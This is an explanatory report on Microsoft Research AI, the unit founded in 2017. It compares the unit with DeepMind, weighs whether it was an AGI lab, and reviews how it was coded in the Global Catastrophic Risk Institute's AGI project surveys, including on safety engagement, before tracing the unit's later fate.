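| Staff | About 100 | About 350 in December 2016, over 700 in December 2017 |
| Position | A unit of Microsoft Research | A subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Base | Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond | London |
| Aim | More general AI and better products | General AI |

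DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a radio interview with Prince Harry that the lab had over 700 employees, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. If DeepMind grew steadily during 2017, it had about 550 people in July, more than five times as many as MSR AI. Some were not researchers, but Hassabis also said that more than 400 employees had doctorates, about four times the number of people in Microsoft's unit.

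Business Insider reported that DeepMind's staff costs almost doubled to £200 million in 2017. DeepMind had an average of about 525 employees that year, so this comes to roughly £380,000 each, including pensions and travel. At that rate, 100 people would cost £38 million a year, but this is only a rough guide because Microsoft may have paid its researchers quite differently.

Microsoft Research as a whole had about 1,000 people, more than DeepMind, and did important AI work outside the new unit, such as the machine reading research in Beijing. Microsoft could reasonably claim that its whole research organisation matched DeepMind in size, but MSR AI alone did not.

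DeepMind was also more independent. Hassabis said that when Google bought the company, he had insisted on staying in London and building the research team there. DeepMind had its own chief executive and filed its own accounts, which showed a loss of £164 million in 2016. MSR AI belonged to a research organisation inside a division that also ran Bing and Cortana. But DeepMind did work for its owner too, and its first revenue, £40 million in 2016, came from projects with Google. Google Brain, which TechCrunch described as Google's own project, would still have been a closer match for MSR AI's position.

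Calling the unit "roughly analogous" to DeepMind is fair about its long-term aim but misleading about its size and independence. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote DeepMind as working "from the premise that AI needs to be general". Horvitz had similar ambitions. Quartz wrote that he had tried for nearly 25 years to make machines as capable as people. He had given each of his employees in Redmond a copy of David McCullough's *The Wright Brothers* and told them to read every word so they would see what it took to invent an industry. But his unit also had to improve products like Excel, and he described its work on general AI cautiously.

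### Was it an AGI laboratory?

Clark made the boldest claim in *Issue 51* of his newsletter *Import AI*, dated 17 July 2017. He wrote that Microsoft was turning part of its research organisation into a "dedicated AGI-development shop" that would compete with OpenAI and DeepMind, and joked that everyone was getting an AGI lab. He described the unit as Microsoft's remedy for its diffuse research.

Clark knew the field well, but he worked at OpenAI and was describing a new competitor. People at an AGI laboratory may also be quick to assume that other laboratories are pursuing AGI.

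A workshop two years later offers a way to check his description. Microsoft Research (2019) invited doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to Redmond in September 2019 for an event called Microsoft Research AI Breakthroughs. Horvitz opened it, and nine talks followed. Their subjects included:

- making machine learning reliable when someone has tampered with its data
- guidelines for designing AI products that people can work with easily
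- digital assistants that use several of a person's devices at once
- reinforcement learning, both in simulations and in physical systems

None of the nine titles mentioned general AI, but several groups did combine fields, as Shum had promised. Jianfeng Gao's team worked on captioning images and on navigation using both vision and language. Alex Polozov's group combined neural networks, which are good at finding patterns in data, with the exact rules of formal logic. Sean Andrist described lifts, virtual receptionists and direction-giving robots, which all had to interpret their surroundings while interacting with people.

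The event was for young researchers Microsoft might have wanted to hire, so the organisers had reason to show as much variety as possible. Even so, the programme looks like that of a broad AI laboratory with some integrated projects. "Dedicated AGI-development shop" was too strong a description, and Clark's complaint about diffuse research would still have partly applied.

SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft launches new lab to explore multi-purpose AI, adds ethics panel* (2017) was less dramatic, describing MSR AI as the latest in a string of corporate labs, after a DeepMind research team in Canada and a Baidu campus in Silicon Valley. This reading fits the evidence better because it does not depend on how much of the work was about general AI.

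### What did the analysts think?

Two industry analysts who attended the London event paid much less attention to general AI, and neither used the term in their account or compared the unit with DeepMind. This may be because they had listened to Shum, who did not use the term in his post that day, whereas Bloomberg and Weinberger had interviewed Horvitz.

Constellation Research's analyst considered the cross-disciplinary approach good practice for basic research and thought Microsoft was one of the few companies that could afford it. The analyst worried about speed, because many companies were rushing to use AI and Microsoft could not let a long research programme delay its products, though it had usually balanced the two well.

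The analyst was more concerned about TensorFlow, Google's free software for building machine learning systems. If developers adopted it widely, they might also store their data and run their programs with Google, and Microsoft would lose cloud customers. Microsoft's AI products were also poorly connected to each other. For example, a presenter could name a person in a PowerPoint picture, but the Seeing AI app would not recognise that person. A unit created to bring separate technologies together might have helped connect them, but engineers could also have done this without any progress towards general AI.

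The warning about speed is hard to test because Microsoft did not report how long MSR AI's research took to reach customers. The greater risk for researchers may have been that product work would take them away from research, as it had for Gao's team.

CCS Insight described MSR AI as a "more focussed division" for solving specific problems, which is almost the opposite of Clark's description. Its analyst wrote more about ethics and customers. The analyst thought ethics did not yet have much influence on which AI supplier a business chose, but that Microsoft still had to address it because many people feared AI would destroy jobs.

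A more immediate problem was that customers had been slow to use the AI features in Microsoft's products, mainly because they did not know about them. The analyst wanted Microsoft to show businesses which uses were worth paying for, and to make deep learning systems easier to explain. The analyst also thought businesses would probably buy AI from several suppliers, so Microsoft could do well without beating DeepMind at anything.

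### The surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, included MSR AI in its 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects.

The researchers looked for every project that was trying to build AGI. For the second survey, they searched the web, academic databases, AGI journals and conference papers. They added Crunchbase, a company database; GitHub, a code-sharing site; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had published any update within three years. They then read each project's public material and categorized the project by seven attributes.

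Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries in 2020, compared with the 45 Baum had counted in 2017. Most of the increase came from better searching, since they also raised the 2017 count to 70. Of those 70, 57 projects were still active in 2020, and the other 15 in the 2020 count were new.

However, the number of projects is a poor measure of effort. DeepMind doubled its staff in a year and still counted as one project. The surveys therefore cannot show whether companies were putting much more work into general AI, as the 2017 press coverage implied.

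The 2020 entry for MSR AI was as follows.

| Attribute | Coding |
|---|---|
| Institution | Public corporation |
| Open-source code | No |
| Military connections | Unspecified |
| Country | United States |
| Stated goals | Intellectual |
| Engagement on AGI safety | Unspecified |
| Size | Medium-large |

"Intellectual" means the project's goal was to advance knowledge. In 2017 Baum had also coded it as humanitarian, meaning its goal was to benefit humanity. The second survey more strictly excluded statements from a project's parent organisation, which may explain the change.

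Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that much of the unit's work was not specifically about AGI. Where a project mixed AGI with other research, they tried to judge the size of the AGI part alone. They rated MSR AI medium-large, which meant about 30 to 50 full-time staff, though they also considered funding, publications and other signs of size. The rating suggests that less than half of MSR AI worked on AGI, but it is an outside estimate and the entry gives no count. They rated DeepMind and OpenAI as large and placed both among the four largest projects in the world.

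### Did the survey miss safety work?

Fitzgerald and colleagues rated MSR AI "unspecified" on safety because they found too little information to judge. They found that its aerial robotics group paid extensive attention to safety, but this meant aircraft safety. In their overview, however, they grouped unspecified projects with those that openly dismissed AGI safety, under the heading "not engaged". A reader who saw only the overview could easily think worse of MSR AI than the evidence justified.

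Aether, Microsoft's ethics panel, would not have been enough to change the coding, because it mainly considered harm from particular uses of AI. A company can guard against those harms without working on AGI safety, which is about whether people could control a very capable general system and make sure it had acceptable goals.

Horvitz's 2017 workshop on AI disasters and his podcast remarks about far more intelligent systems are better evidence, and they show that he took the subject seriously. The survey had a "moderate" category for projects that acknowledged AGI safety without having a dedicated programme. It gave the Swiss company Nnaisense that rating because one of its founders seemed moderately concerned and had once proposed a safety research project. By that standard, MSR AI should probably have been "moderate" too. An "active" rating would have required a dedicated effort, which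 Microsoft had not announced.

Another, more general weakness of the method is that Fitzgerald and colleagues used only published information, as they acknowledged, and companies have reasons to keep internal reviews private. Horvitz, for instance, did not name the customers Microsoft had lost over ethical concerns. If MSR AI had tested its systems for dangerous behaviour and published nothing, it would have received the same rating as if it had done no tests.

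Published statements can also make a project look better than it is. Mauhn, a small Belgian company, was rated "moderate" based on a website motto about ethics and safety. Very few companies listed profit as a goal, though most presumably wanted it. MSR AI's entry doesn't mention profit, though Horvitz had talked about improving products Microsoft sold.

### What happened to MSR AI?

The unit's two most senior leaders left their posts within three years. Shum left Microsoft on 1 February 2020. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had taken over his duties as soon as the company announced the departure, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s head of AI and research to leave the company*. GeekWire reported that Shum would continue to advise Nadella and Gates.

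Later in 2020 Horvitz became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer, a company-wide role, and Peter Lee replaced him as head of Microsoft Research. GeekWire reported both appointments but did not name a new head of MSR AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues, who collected most of their data between June and September 2020, still listed Horvitz as its leader. He may have kept the job for a while, or the unit's website may have been out of date. There appears to be no public record of a successor.

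It is also unclear when Microsoft stopped using the name. The September 2019 workshop used it, and the unit still had a website when Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote their 2020 entry. No announcement has turned up that Microsoft closed, merged or renamed the unit. At least some of its people stayed in the company's research laboratories. *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group*, a Microsoft Research staff page for a group in the Redmond laboratory, lists Horvitz as chief scientific officer alongside Andrist and Saleema Amershi, who both spoke at the 2019 workshop. They may have belonged to that group all along, so the page does not prove that MSR AI merged into the Redmond laboratory.

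Microsoft later confused the unit with the much larger division around it. On an undated page, Microsoft describes Microsoft Research AI as bringing together researchers and more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers under Shum, but that was the AI and Research Group of 2016.

In 2019 Microsoft took another route to general AI by investing $1 billion in OpenAI, which would develop it with the help of Azure. Two years earlier, Bloomberg and Clark had both named OpenAI as a competitor of MSR AI. On the rough estimate above, $1 billion would have paid the unit's staff for about twenty years.

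A later Fortune article called the decision to invest in OpenAI "a subtle acknowledgment" that Microsoft's internal efforts were falling short. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's reading of Nadella's motives. OpenAI also needed a great deal of computing power, so the deal brought work to Azure, which Microsoft could have wanted even if it was happy with its own researchers. The investment does show that by 2019 Microsoft was not relying on MSR AI alone.

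Microsoft Research's page about its AI work still lists a better understanding of artificial general intelligence among the aims of the whole organisation. By January 2024 it also had a laboratory called AI Frontiers, according to the laboratory's page (Microsoft Research, 2024; updated July 2026). Its director, Ece Kamar, appears on the same Redmond staff page as Horvitz. There is no clear evidence that the laboratory grew out of the 2017 unit, despite their similar names. As of 2026, Microsoft also develops AI outside its research laboratories.
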